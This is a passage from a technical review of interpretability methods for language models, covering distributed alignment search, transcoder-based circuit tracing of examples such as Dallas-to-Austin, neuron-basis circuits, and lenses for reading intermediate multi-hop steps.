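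The table gives results for Llama-3.1-8B. Each entry is the average IIA across layers in percent, with the best layer in brackets.

| Variable | DAS | Neurons | SAE units | Whole activation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Position of the right option | 77 (91) | 66 (73) | 58 (65) | 46 (68) |
| Continent of a city | 75 (83) | 68 (80) | 64 (72) | 53 (62) |
| Language of a city | 63 (70) | 58 (64) | 55 (57) | 47 (57) |
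| Country of a city | 58 (64) | 53 (59) | 50 (57) | 47 (53) |
| Carried digit in addition | 54 (65) | 47 (58) | 38 (55) | 35 (45) |

DAS did best on every row, and SAE units did worse than plain neurons. DAS has an advantage because it can choose any direction, while the other methods must choose from a fixed list. The comparison with neurons is stronger evidence against SAEs for these variables, because SAE units and neurons both come from fixed lists and were selected the same way.

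Even a crude swap of the whole activation can produce a high IIA. For the letter of the right option, it reached 100% at the best layer. By that layer, the activation may contain little else that affects the answer, or the test may not measure what else the swap changed. The average across layers was 77%, so the crude swap doesn't work equally well everywhere.

The carried digit in addition is a case where the suspected algorithm may be wrong. In 17 + 25, the units add to 12, so a person carries a 1. In 30 + 47, there is nothing to carry. If a model does the same, replacing the carried digit in the first sum with the one from the second should change the answer from 42 to 32. In Gemma-2-2B, the results were no better than chance, and in Llama they were weak. Mueller and colleagues suggest that the models may have no such variable or may encode it in a way that linear methods miss.

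*Arithmetic in the Wild* makes it more plausible that Llama does not represent a carried digit. Feucht and colleagues found that the model represents a sum by its position on several circles, with periods such as 2, 5 and 10. On the circle of period 10, 4 and 14 share a position. They also identified 28 neurons in the layer 18 MLP, about 0.2% of its neurons, that compute these positions. A model that adds this way may never need to carry a digit, in which case no search method would find one.

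### A dictionary built from labels

Researchers can also construct feature directions directly from what they know about a task. *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2025) does this for indirect object identification, in which the model reads a sentence such as "After Mary and Tom arrived at the park, Tom handed the ball to" and should continue with "Mary". Wang and others had already shown that three properties of the sentence matter in GPT-2 Small: the name that occurs once, the name that occurs twice, and which of them comes first.

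For each value of each property, Makelov and colleagues averaged the activations over all sentences with that value and subtracted the overall average. The vector for "the single name is Mary", for example, is

$$u_{\text{Mary}} = \mathbb{E}[h \mid \text{single name} = \text{Mary}] - \mathbb{E}[h].$$

The edit from Mary to Alice subtracts $u_{\text{Mary}}$ and adds $u_{\text{Alice}}$. It counts as correct if it leads to the same next word as the real activation from the same sentence with Alice in Mary's place.

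Edits with these averages gave precise control over each property. Ordinary SAEs did much worse, even after training on sentences from the task. TopK SAEs and another newer design, gated SAEs, came close to the labelled dictionary after training on those sentences. The researchers also measured how much of the activation each edit replaced. Without this check, an SAE with one unit for every combination of names and order could appear to change a single name while replacing the whole activation.

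This method is less flexible than DAS, so it is less likely to create an effect the model doesn't normally have. Averages depend only on the activations and the labels, and nobody adjusts them to produce a particular answer. But it relies on knowing the right properties. Wang and others had already traced the task through the model by hand, and the sentences all follow the same few templates.

### Maps that fit any algorithm

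DAS assumes that a variable occupies a set of directions. This holds for the circles that represent weekdays and months, because a circle lies in a plane. It may not hold for every variable, since some small recurrent networks store sequences in a way that no set of directions captures. Researchers can extend DAS by replacing the rotation with a more flexible reversible function. They apply the function to both activations, exchange part of the results and apply the inverse.

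Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that this goes wrong if the function can be arbitrarily complex. Any algorithm for a task is then a causal abstraction of any network, with an IIA of 100%, under five assumptions:

1. The possible inputs are countable, as texts are.
2. No two inputs produce the same activation at any layer.
3. At every layer, some activation leads to each possible output.
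4. The network has enough neurons, in a suitable order, to give each variable in the algorithm its own share.
5. The network solves the task.

Roughly, the function can carry out the algorithm itself. Each activation identifies the input that produced it, so the function can map that activation to the values the algorithm would have computed for that input. After a swap, it can return an activation that makes the network give the output the algorithm predicts. These extra activations are available because real inputs occupy only a countable set of points in a continuous space.

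The second assumption is plausible for language models, since Sutter and colleagues proved that, ignoring rounding, it almost always holds for transformers with random weights. The third can fail in theory, though they cite evidence that language models can produce all their outputs in practice.

Their experiments went further than the theorem by using networks that didn't solve the task. They searched Pythia models with 31 to 410 million parameters for a variable that records the order of the names in indirect object identification. With a flexible eight-layer function, the search reached 100% IIA on models with random weights. These models had learned nothing about names or sentences, so the function must have supplied the computation. Researchers therefore face the dilemma in the paper's title: a linear search may miss variables that a model encodes in other ways, while an unrestricted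 search can find variables that aren't there.

One reply is to test on new material. When the training and test sentences contained different names, the flexible function's IIA was low. A function that had found how the model represents the order of names should have worked for any names. The theorem doesn't guarantee this generalisation, since it proves only that a suitable function exists, not that anyone can learn it from limited data. Held-out entities, as in *RAVEL*, are therefore a better safeguard than held-out sentences about the same entities.

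Another reply is to consider how complex the function has to be. The largest Pythia model began to master the task around training step 3,000. The eight-layer function reached nearly perfect IIA throughout training, so its score could not be used to tell what the model had learned. Functions with one or two layers reached that level only later, and linear functions came close only in the fully trained model, roughly in step with the model's own accuracy. This pattern is a reason to prefer linear functions for measuring what a model has learned. But Sutter and colleagues could give no formal reason for preferring them, and linear functions sometimes achieved a higher IIA than the model's own accuracy, so they may also learn part of the task themselves.

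A search restricted to linear functions misses little if models rarely use other encodings. According to *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025), nobody had yet found a causal variable with a non-linear encoding in a pretrained large language model. This is weak evidence that such encodings are rare, because most searches were linear and could not have found one.

### Switching on a dormant pathway

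Linear searches can also produce an effect through a route that the model doesn't normally use. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) illustrated this in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* with a network that copies its input. Given $x$, its three hidden units take the values $(x, 0, x)$, and its output is $2h_2 + h_3$. Only the third unit carries the input to the output. The first follows the input but doesn't affect the output, and the second is dormant, meaning that it could affect the output but is always zero.

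With a base input of 1 and a source input of 5, swapping the third unit changes the output from 1 to 5, as it should. But so does a swap along the direction (0.71, 0.71, 0), which doesn't involve the third unit. The base activation is (1, 0, 1) and the source activation is (5, 0, 5), so the swap gives (3, 2, 1), and the output is 2 × 2 + 1 = 5. The swap uses the difference between the inputs in the first unit to change the second unit, which changes the output. On ordinary inputs the second unit is never 2, so the swap has created a pathway that the network doesn't use.

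The danger is greatest inside an MLP. In GPT-2 Small, each MLP has 3,072 neurons but writes only 768 numbers to the residual stream, so at least three quarters of the dimensions inside it have no effect on its output. Makelov and colleagues applied DAS to the MLP in layer 8 to find a direction that encodes the order of the names in indirect object identification. They measured how far each swap reduced the model's preference for the right name. A score above 100% means that the model came to prefer the wrong name on average. The best direction scored 46.7%, but after they removed the part that couldn't affect the MLP's output, it scored 13.5%. Swapping the entire MLP activation scored −8%, so it slightly strengthened the preference for the right name.

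In the residual stream, by contrast, swapping the whole activation scored 123.6%, and a single direction found by DAS scored 140.7% and changed the predicted name in 74.8% of cases. Earlier work had shown that the model passes along the order of the names at this point, and further tests supported the DAS direction.

In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) reject the word "illusion". They argue that natural activations vary along directions that don't affect later layers, so even an accurate subspace will usually include some of that variation, and removing it can weaken a good swap. They also note that the suspicious direction in the MLP changed the predicted name in only 4.2% of cases. They consider this a failed search because DAS has reached an IIA of around 85% on other tasks.

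To support the first argument, they apply the same test to the third unit in the small network. Removing the part of its direction that can't affect the output leaves (0, 0.4, 0.2). A swap along this vector gives an output of 1.8 instead of 5, so the third unit seems to fail, even though it is the one unit that carries the input. However, the vector's length is only 0.45, and a proper swap uses a direction of length 1. When the vector is rescaled to that length, the output is 5 and the third unit passes. The direction (0.71, 0.71, 0) then passes too, because the network's output depends on only one direction and both vectors reduce to it. The small network is therefore too simple to settle the dispute. Makelov and colleagues themselves note that rotating its hidden layer would swap the roles of the good and bad directions.

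The objection about the low IIA is stronger, but it doesn't remove the problem. Several components of GPT-2 contribute to the same answer, so one can matter without changing the predicted word by itself. The comparison with the entire MLP is better evidence, because if the layer normally passed on the order of the names, swapping all of it should have had at least some effect in the expected direction. The layer may contain two such signals that normally cancel, but Makelov and colleagues consider this unlikely to occur in every layer where they would expect to find such a direction. Researchers can guard against the problem by also swapping the whole component and checking that the altered activation stays within the range of ordinary ones.

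*Parasite Features* (2026) shows that rotations and other linear functions remain vulnerable. In one example, the network has an extra neuron with no causal role. An alignment can merge this neuron and the direction that carries grammatical number (singular or plural) into one apparent feature by using a direction at 45 degrees to both. A researcher might then count the inert neuron as part of how the network represents number.

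### Sorting inputs by whether the swap works

An IIA of 78% could mean that a swap works fairly well on all inputs, or perfectly on some and badly on others. Li, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Bucketing the Good Apples*, proposed a way to tell which. They link two inputs if swapping in either direction gives the predicted output, then look for large groups in which at least 98% of pairs are linked. They then train a classifier to predict which new inputs belong to each group.

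Li and colleagues first tried this on a GPT-2 model they had trained to evaluate "(A and B) or C", where A, B and C are simple comparisons between tokens. DAS found a subspace at an early token that seemed to hold the final answer, with an IIA of about 0.78. The swaps worked within a group of inputs where "A and B" was false. On those inputs the final answer equals C, so the subspace probably held C. They then added "A and B" to the algorithm as a separate variable and repeated the process until they had recovered all the steps.

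In a more realistic test, Gemma-2-2B read ten similar statements about who filled which container with which drink, then answered a question about one of them. The suspected intermediate value was the position of the relevant statement. Only 24% of pairs had a link, but the swaps worked well for the first three statements and the last. A classifier using SAE units as input could pick out new prompts on which the IIA was 98%. The classifier is more useful than an average for checking a single answer, because it indicates whether the explanation applies to that prompt.

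However, a high IIA within a group does not always show that the subspace represents the variable. Li and colleagues also used multi-task DAS to look for the language of a city in Llama-3.1-8B. The IIA on held-out examples was only 14.3%, and about 10% of pairs had a link. The method found groups of English-speaking and Spanish-speaking cities with an IIA of about 98%. But when both cities in a pair have the same language, swapping the language should change nothing, so even a subspace with no information about language would pass. A swap would have to turn one language into the other to show that the model represents English and Spanish there, and swaps between languages mostly failed.

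## How is the chain of steps behind one answer traced?

An inference step leads from one value to another, so finding Texas or Paris in an activation reveals only part of the step. A researcher also has to find out what produced that value and how later computation uses it. Searches such as DAS can test these links, but only for variables that someone already suspects. Circuit tracing works backwards from one answer through the units that contributed to it, so nobody has to name the intermediate values first.

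### Units that span a layer

SAEs are poorly suited to tracing these steps because they decompose activations but not the computation between them. Suppose one SAE has a unit for Dallas just before an MLP, and another has one for Texas just after it. The link between the two units runs through the MLP's neurons, each with its own nonlinear function, and a single SAE unit usually involves many neurons. Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024), in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, argue that tracing such links either produces circuits too large to read or mixes up what holds on one prompt with what holds in general.

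Their solution is the transcoder, a sparse substitute for the MLP. It has an encoder and a decoder like an SAE, but it learns to predict the MLP's output $y$ from its input $x$:

$$a = f(W_e x + b_e), \qquad \hat y = W_d\, a + b_d.$$

A single unit can read "Dallas" and write "Texas", so it represents the transition from one to the other. Because the nonlinear function $f$ acts on each unit separately, what one unit writes reaches the next unit's encoder through only additions and multiplications, as long as attention stays fixed.

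Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, extended the idea to cross-layer transcoders. Each unit reads the residual stream at one layer but can write to the MLP output of that layer and every later one. The prediction for layer $\ell$ adds up what all units at or below it write there:

$$\hat y^{\,\ell} = \sum_{k=1}^{\ell} W_d^{k\to\ell}\, a^k.$$

Training minimises the squared error over all layers plus a sparsity penalty. The Anthropic researchers trained these transcoders on an 18-layer research model and on Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from 2024. The largest transcoder had 10 million units for the research model and 30 million for Haiku.

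A cross-layer transcoder shortens the chains a researcher has to follow, because each of its units can write to many layers. On the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", per-layer transcoders gave a path of seven units that all represented Copenhagen, each passing the same information to the next. The cross-layer transcoder replaced them with units in the first layer. But the per-layer version also showed Copenhagen units activating a Denmark unit, and the two kinds of unit then reinforcing each other. If the original model does this too, the shorter graph leaves out part of its computation.

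### A copy that is exact on one prompt

Replacing every MLP with the transcoder's prediction gives a replacement model, whose errors build up from layer to layer. Even with the largest transcoder, the most likely token from the 18-layer model's replacement matched the original's on only about 50% of test prompts. Ameisen and colleagues had kept only prompts that the original answered correctly with less than 80% confidence, which excluded the easiest ones.

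To study a particular prompt, researchers correct the copy so that it gives exactly the same output as the original model on that prompt. They run the original, record the difference between each real MLP output and the copy's prediction, and add that difference back as a constant. They also hold the attention weights and normalisation scaling factors at their values from the original run. The corrected copy is called a local replacement model. The added constants, called error nodes, affect later units but have no inputs of their own, so the graph doesn't show where their content came from.

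The exact match is no evidence that the copy works like the original, because even a transcoder with random weights would match if the error nodes were large enough.

### From edges to a readable graph

The next step is to build an attribution graph, whose nodes are the active units, the prompt's tokens, the error nodes and the most likely output tokens. An edge measures how much one node directly contributes to another. For a source unit $s$ and a target unit $t$, its weight is

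$$A_{s\to t} = a_s \sum_{\ell_s \le \ell < \ell_t} \big(d_s^{\,\ell}\big)^{\!\top} J_{\ell\to t}\; e_t.$$

Here $a_s$ is the source's activation, $d_s^{\,\ell}$ is the decoder vector it writes at layer $\ell$, and $e_t$ is the target's encoder vector. The Jacobian matrix $J_{\ell\to t}$ describes how a change in the residual stream at the source's token and layer $\ell$ reaches the target. It includes paths through the residual stream and the fixed attention heads but leaves out paths through other MLPs, which have their own edges.

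Suppose a Texas unit is active at the token "Dallas" with strength 2 and writes the vector (0.6, 0.8). An attention head with weight 0.5 copies this vector to the last token without changing its direction. A "say Austin" unit there has the encoder vector (1, 0.5), so the edge is

$$2 \times 0.5 \times (0.6 \times 1 + 0.8 \times 0.5) = 1.0.$$

Suppose the "say a capital" units add 1.5 to the Texas edge's 1.0, and an error node contributes −0.3. The total input to the "say Austin" unit is then 2.2, which is above its threshold of 2, so the unit is active. Without the Texas edge, its input would be 1.2 and it would be inactive.

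Even a short prompt can produce millions of edges. To decide which nodes to keep, Ameisen and colleagues take the absolute value of each edge and scale the edges into each node so that they add up to 1. They then multiply the edges along every path from a node to the output and add the products. For example, if the output gets 20% of its input directly from the Texas unit and 60% from "say Austin", which gets half of its own input from Texas, then Texas has an influence of 0.2 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.5. By default, they keep the nodes that account for about 80% of the total influence, which typically removes nine nodes out of ten.

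A pruned graph can still contain hundreds of nodes, so researchers read texts that activate each unit and group units with the same role. In one prompt about an acronym, three units responded to the word "Digital" in different contexts. The researchers grouped them because only the word's first letter, D, mattered for the answer. The grouping depends on the prompt and the researcher's judgement.

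Finally, researchers test the graph on the original model. They change the activations of a group, often to a negative multiple of their normal values, and check whether later groups and the output change as expected from the graph. Because they again keep attention fixed, the intervention largely repeats the calculation that produced the direct edges. Tests of those edges are therefore almost certain to pass and are uninformative. Effects that travel through several units, and effects on the answer itself, are better evidence.

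### From Dallas to Austin

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) applied the method to an unfinished sentence about the capital of the state that Dallas is in. Claude 3.5 Haiku completes it with "Austin". On one path in the graph, the units for Dallas activated a group of units for Texas. Another path ran from the word "capital" to units that promote naming a capital. The two paths met at units that promote "Austin".

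There were also direct positive edges from Dallas to Austin, so the model may have combined two-step reasoning with a memorised association. Whether it reasoned in two steps therefore has no simple yes or no answer.

When Lindsey and colleagues suppressed the Dallas units, the Texas units weakened but the "say a capital" units stayed largely unchanged, and the model named other state capitals. Suppressing the "capital" units weakened the "say a capital" units and left the Texas units largely unchanged. When they suppressed the "say a capital" units, the model stopped completing the sentence with a capital.

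The researchers then looked for units that represent another US state. A prompt about Oakland gave a similar graph, with California in place of Texas. When they suppressed the Texas units in the Dallas prompt and switched on the California units, the model answered "Sacramento". Swaps with places other than US states also worked, but some required stronger activations.

This is good evidence that the Texas step is present and used, because the Texas units were active on the ordinary run and the model's answer followed the state that replaced Texas. The evidence that the step is separable is weaker. "Say a capital" stayed largely intact when the researchers suppressed Dallas, but they didn't check whether everything else the model represents about the city did too. One of the Texas units responds to law and government in Texas, which this question doesn't involve. The swap also can't show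 how much of the original answer came through Texas and how much through the shortcut, because strong interventions can override a path that normally contributes a lot.

Patel, Zhang and Hu (2026) later tested the same kind of question on a larger scale in *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs*. They had GPT-5 mini, a small OpenAI model, group the units based on their descriptions, a task that can take a person one to two hours per graph. They used 100 questions about capitals, half with a US state as the intermediate step and half with a country. In Gemma-2-2B's graphs, the pipeline found a group for the right state or country in 97 cases. It missed the relevant units in two others, and in the last case the pruned graph contained none.

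GPT-5 mini was also given the prompt, so it could have guessed which group to look for. But, as expected, deleting the groups lowered the probability of the right answer and doubling their activity raised it, even on questions Gemma had answered wrongly. On arithmetic, the automatic labels were too coarse to capture the structure earlier work had found.

Several groups have rebuilt the method for open models and reproduced many of Anthropic's findings, according to a 2025 review on Neuronpedia, a website for exploring the units inside models. *Verifying Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Its Computational Graph* (2025) feeds such graphs to classifiers that judge written reasoning steps.

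### What the graphs leave out

Lindsey and colleagues got satisfying insight from about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and chose their published cases from these. The Dallas example therefore shows what the method can find when it succeeds, rather than its typical result.

Error nodes are one reason a trace can fail. In the largest transcoders, the average reconstruction error was about 11.5% for the 18-layer model and 21.7% for Claude 3.5 Haiku. Ameisen and colleagues calculate how much of the influence on the output comes from the prompt's tokens, with the rest coming from error nodes. For "Examiner interviews are available via", which the 18-layer model completes with "telephone", the tokens' share was 61% with a cross-layer transcoder and 37% with per-layer ones. These figures come from a single example, and the problem can be much worse. When Claude refused a request for malware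 written in scrambled letters, nearly all the nodes at the scrambled words were error nodes, so the researchers couldn't trace why it refused.

Because attention is held fixed, the graph also doesn't explain why an attention head attended to one word rather than another. After "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", a model should continue with "Sally". The graph has an edge from the earlier "Sally" to the answer, but it omits the interesting part of the computation, which is that the head attended to "Sally" because the word just before it matched the current word, "Aunt". Similarly, for a multiple-choice question about the end of the Second World War, the graph traced the answer "B" to the letter B in the prompt but left out how the model had recognised 1945 as the right year.

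The graphs also show only active units, although inactive ones can matter too. Claude 3.5 Haiku has units that make it more likely to say it can't answer, and units for familiar names suppress them. To learn why the model answered a question about Michael Jordan, a researcher needs to look at the suppressed units.

Transcoder units can also be too specific because of the same splitting and absorption that affect SAEs. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Claude completes with "during", and no unit was active on all twelve.

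Across 20 prompts, a unit's influence on a later unit in the graph had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the measured effect of deleting the earlier unit. Making the same change in the local replacement model and the original model produced effects one layer later with a cosine similarity of about 0.8, but the effects diverged much more after several layers. A graph is therefore more reliable for short links than for a long chain of steps.

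The transcoder may even add a shorter route that the model doesn't use. It can reproduce the outputs of every layer exactly and still get the mechanism wrong. Transformer Circuits Thread, Anthropic's online research journal, describes such a failure on the absolute value function, which two neurons can compute exactly as $\mathrm{ReLU}(x) + \mathrm{ReLU}(-x)$. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* shows that, in a small logical network whose steps were known, the transcoder rewrote a chain of several steps as a sum of single-step paths. Its sparsity penalty could encourage this. In the Dallas case, such a rewrite would replace some of the path through Texas with a direct link from Dallas to Austin. The direct link in the graph could therefore be partly an artefact, while the swap supports the Texas step.

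### Planned words in models of different sizes

An intermediate value can also be a word that the model has not written yet. After "Someone who handles financial records is", the next word should be "an", but only because "accountant" will follow. In *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, Hanna and Ameisen (2026) traced this choice in five Qwen-3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. The largest chose "an" in more than 80% of the cases that required it, and the two smallest always chose "a".

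In the 14-billion-parameter model, units for "accountant" activated units that promote "a" or "an". Deleting the units for the planned word made "an" less likely in cases the model had gotten right. Multiplying their activity by five made "an" more likely in cases the model had gotten wrong, and this also worked in the 4- and 8-billion-parameter models. Boosting random units did not help. The interventions had little effect when the correct article was "a", which is more common, so the plan seems to matter mainly when the correct article is not the model's default.

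Hanna and Ameisen also tested whether the units for a planned word, such as "accountant", promote the article "an" directly or through intermediate units. When they boosted the planning units but froze all the others, the effect was much weaker. At least part of the influence therefore passes through the "say a/an" units, as the graph had indicated.

Rhyming couplets gave a more mixed result. Lindsey and colleagues found that Claude 3.5 Haiku activates units for a rhyming word such as "rabbit" before it starts the second line, in about half of the poems they studied. In Qwen-3, the graphs contained units for a rhyming sound at the end of the first line. When Hanna and Ameisen swapped that sound for another, the larger models produced the new rhyme up to about 40% of the time, so the models carry a rhyme forward. But they do little to build the second line towards it. With the new rhyme switched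 on, they reached it about as often from the original wording as from the altered wording.

### Tracing a fact that researchers have changed

Nobody knows the full set of true steps behind an answer in a real model, but researchers can change one fact and check whether the graph changes in the right place. Friedman and Song (2026) did this in *Circuit-Diff* by editing weights in several of Gemma-2-2B's MLPs so that the model would, for example, place the Eiffel Tower in Rome. They then compared the edited model's graph with the original model's graph for the same prompt, using the same cross-layer transcoder for both.

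Looking only for differences was not informative. Across 500 edits, an average of 94.4% of the units on the "gained" side counted as newly appeared, although each edit concerned one fact. Friedman and Song therefore measured how much units moved on prompts about facts they hadn't edited, and kept only the units whose movement exceeded 99% of those measurements. This left 14.0% on the gained side and 3.2% on the lost side.

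The selected units were tested by altering whole sets of them in the original model. Over 24 edits, altering the top 5% of appearing units raised the new answer's score by 9.98, compared with 5.90 for an equal number of units with the highest influence in the graph. The sets suppressed the old answer about equally, lowering its score by 42.4 and 41.3 respectively. After the filter for unrelated movement was applied, the high-influence units suppressed it more, with a drop of 35.3 compared with 24.8. Comparison with the edited model therefore helps to find units that promote a new answer, but a standard influence ranking is at least as good for finding units that support the existing one.

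The edit also exposed a weakness in the transcoder. In a test with 20 edits, the share of influence that began at the prompt's tokens typically fell by about 0.3 on prompts about the edited fact and hardly changed on prompts about related facts. This happens because the transcoder still predicts what the MLPs would have output before the edit, so the new information first enters the graph through error nodes. In the Eiffel Tower case, most of the units that disappeared were at the last token, in layers 15 to 25 of a 26-layer model. The graph showed the loss of Paris close to the answer, but the altered step from the tower to its city was at least partly in error nodes, which nobody can interpret.

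### Neurons instead of learned units

A graph built from the model's own neurons would avoid the MLP reconstruction error. Researchers had mostly rejected neurons because many respond to several unrelated things, and Ameisen and colleagues found that transcoders did better than neurons above a fixed threshold. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, argue that earlier comparisons with SAEs put neurons at a disadvantage by using the MLP's output, after its second matrix has mixed the neurons together. Using the neurons before that matrix made the circuits about 100 times smaller.

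Researchers traced how Llama-3.1-8B chooses between singular and plural verbs, such as "are" after "The parents". They used an improved attribution method, which treats the model's nonlinear functions as fixed multipliers on each prompt, and found that about 200 of the more than 450,000 neurons were enough for this task. The model kept nearly all of its preference for the right verb form when all the other neurons were set to their average activity, and lost nearly all of it when only these 200 were.

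For the Dallas question, Arora and colleagues traced 257 neurons in the chat version of the same model and picked 23 with meaningful descriptions, which fell into six groups like those in Claude. The Texas group had two neurons, and suppressing them made the model name the capital of another state. Changing any group except "state" changed the most likely answer. In most of 50 such questions, altering a single "say a capital" neuron switched the answer from the capital to the state. The researchers picked the 23 neurons by hand and chose a suitable strength for each intervention, so the result shows that neurons can reveal the Texas step, but not how often they would reveal an unknown one. *ADAG* (2026) automates the grouping and description of such neurons, and its tests include the capitals questions.

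*Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (Shabalin and Piotrowski, October 2026) suggests that the two approaches find similar circuits because many transcoder units are close copies of single neurons. The paper calls a unit a neuron feature if its encoder and decoder vectors both have a cosine similarity above about 0.6 or 0.7 with those of the same neuron. It treats a neuron's positive and negative activity as two units. The table gives the results for Google's Gemma 3 models, two thirds of the way through the layers, with dictionaries of about 262,000 units.

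| Model | Neuron copies, share of dictionary | Neuron copies, share of activity |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 5.9% | 57.9% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 8.9% | 63.8% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 15.6% | 73.7% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 37.1% | 82.8% |

Across 13 open transcoders for Gemma, Qwen and Llama, these copies made up at least 40% of the graph nodes in the last third of the layers, with one exception at about 38%. They were much rarer in early layers.

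The neuron copies also seem to match the MLP better than the rest of the transcoder does. In Gemma 3 4B, Shabalin and Piotrowski compared how the transcoder and the MLP respond to small changes in their input. The similarity was about 0.3 both for the whole transcoder and for the neuron copies alone, but only about 0.05 for all other units. The copies were also more stable across training runs. When they trained dictionaries of 32,000 units from two random starting points, 9,800 units had a close match in the other dictionary, and 7,600 of these were neuron copies. With a million units, matches rose only to 22,000, about half of them neuron copies.

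The 28 neurons that Feucht and colleagues identified for addition in Llama-3.1-8B have such copies too. Removing what these copies contribute lowered accuracy on addition from 94.3% to 30.6%. A researcher who found these copies with a transcoder would have rediscovered the neurons with considerable extra work.

This weakens the case for learned dictionaries, especially in later layers, where researchers can often trace a step through neurons directly. But dictionaries are still useful. Transcoders were much better than neurons at detecting specific two-word phrases. For 75.6% of the phrases tested, the text that most strongly activated the selected transcoder unit contained the right phrase, compared with almost none for neurons. When Gemma 3 4B translated the Russian word for "red", it activated three neurons that each respond to several unrelated things. Transcoder units combined two to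 four neurons and responded only to red. An intermediate value spread over neurons in this way would be hard to isolate without a learned unit, though Shabalin and Piotrowski are unsure how far the original model itself uses such combinations as units.

A dictionary should therefore have to beat neurons as a baseline. The evidence comes mainly from per-layer transcoders on models with up to 27 billion parameters, and the comparison of responses covers only small changes. For cross-layer transcoders, such as the one behind the Dallas graph, Shabalin and Piotrowski have only preliminary results from two small models. In those models, the units that wrote most to later layers resembled neurons least, which adds to the doubt about whether the shortcuts in graphs like the Dallas one exist in the model.

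## Can an unspoken intermediate step be read and exchanged?

The Eiffel Tower question takes two steps, or hops, and Paris is the bridge entity between them. An attribution graph can reveal a bridge entity, as it did for Texas in the Dallas question, but only after researchers have trained transcoders and read through many units. Translating an activation directly into words takes less work. If "Paris" ranks near the top of those words in the middle layers, a researcher can exchange it for "Rome" and check whether the answer becomes "the Tiber".

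This works best if the model finds Paris before the Seine and represents Paris in much the same way whatever led to it. Recent experiments cast some doubt on both assumptions.

### Hops that appear out of order

If a model took its hops strictly in order, each bridge entity would become readable in a lower layer than anything that depends on it. *Layer-Order Inversion* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested this on two open models, GPT-J-6B and Llama 3 8B, with questions of two to four hops. They used Patchscopes, a method that copies an activation into a placeholder in a second prompt and lets the model continue the text. They counted an entity as readable from the activation if the continuation named it. They kept only questions that the model answered correctly both as a whole and hop by hop.

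On two-hop questions, the bridge entity became readable before the answer, as expected. In Llama 3, the bridge entity became readable at the last token of the subject's name at layer 4.6 on average, and the answer at the last token of the question at layer 10.1. On four-hop questions, however, the answer was readable at the last token by layer 4.2, before the first bridge entity became readable at the subject at layer 5.6. At the last token, the order was completely reversed, from the answer at layer 4.2 to the first bridge entity at layer 19.4. The pattern was weaker in GPT-J, where the answer to four-hop questions became readable at layer 9.5, after the first bridge entity at layer 5.4. The GPT-J test used only 42 four-hop questions.

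Liu and colleagues explain the reversal by direct recall. In their account, early layers recall many facts related to the question's words, sometimes including the final answer, and attention in deeper layers selects among them. To test whether this early recall matters, they ran each question with noise added to the subject, copied single activations from that run into a normal one, and measured how much the probability of the right answer fell. They conclude that early recall at the end of the question influences the choice of answer, especially in the weaker model and on questions with more hops. This fits earlier work they cite, which found that models can still answer some multi-hop questions after researchers remove their knowledge of the first hop.

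Patchscopes is noisy in early layers, where a continuation may name the right entity by accident. The reversal on Llama 3's four-hop questions remained after Liu and colleagues filtered out suspicious continuations. The model may also complete a hop while processing the copied activation, which would make the entity seem to appear too early. Looking for the bridge entity before the answer is still reasonable for two-hop questions. But direct recall can run alongside step-by-step recall, so finding Paris doesn't show that the model used it to reach the answer.

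### One entity, several representations

Models often fail to combine two facts they know. In the same tests, Llama 3 got 420 of 1,029 two-hop questions wrong although it answered both single hops correctly. *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studied this failure in an eight-layer transformer trained from scratch on invented facts. The training data included every fact on its own but combined only some of them into two-hop questions. The model learned to answer new two-hop questions if the second fact was one of those combined in training. Otherwise its accuracy stayed near chance.

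Zhang and colleagues then tested whether the model represents an entity the same way in different contexts. They found the bridge entity at layer 5 of a two-hop question and replaced its activation with one from a different fact that leads to the same entity. If the two representations match, the model should still give the same answer. The swap usually changed the answer early in training, but later the answer usually stayed the same, and this shift coincided with the model's success on new two-hop questions. The representation therefore depended at first on which fact had led to the entity, and the model could combine facts once that dependence had faded.

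The remaining failures had another cause. The model finds the answer to a single-hop question by layer 5, so the upper layers only have to pass it on and never learn to apply single-hop facts to a bridge entity computed in the lower layers. When Zhang and colleagues made the upper four layers share their weights with the lower four, the model succeeded on all types of two-hop question.

The result shows a risk in finding a direction for Paris in one context and using it in another, which is a reason to derive such directions from many contexts. However, the result comes from a small model trained on symbols, which may differ from a large language model in many ways.

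### From the logit lens to the Jacobian lens

The unembedding matrix, $W_U$, turns a model's last activation into token scores. The logit lens applies this matrix to an activation from an earlier layer. It works well near the end of the model, but it relies on earlier layers using the same directions as the last one. The tuned lens first passes the activation through a linear map, which researchers train separately for each layer so that the result matches the model's final prediction.

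Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, introduced the Jacobian lens, or J-lens, which uses a map that nobody has to train. A Jacobian is a table of derivatives. Here, each entry gives the change in one number of the final activation per small change in one number of an earlier activation. The J-lens averages these tables:

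$$J_\ell = \operatorname{mean}\left(\frac{\partial\, h_L(u)}{\partial\, h_\ell(t)}\right), \qquad u \ge t.$$

Here $h_\ell(t)$ is the activation at layer $\ell$ and position $t$, and $h_L(u)$ is the final activation at position $u$. The mean runs over every $t$, every $u$ from there to the end of the text, and 1,000 prompts of 128 tokens each. To read an activation, researchers multiply it by $J_\ell$ and then apply the model's own last steps, which are a rescaling and the unembedding matrix:

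$$\mathrm{lens}(h_\ell) = \mathrm{softmax}\big(W_U\,\mathrm{norm}(J_\ell h_\ell)\big).$$

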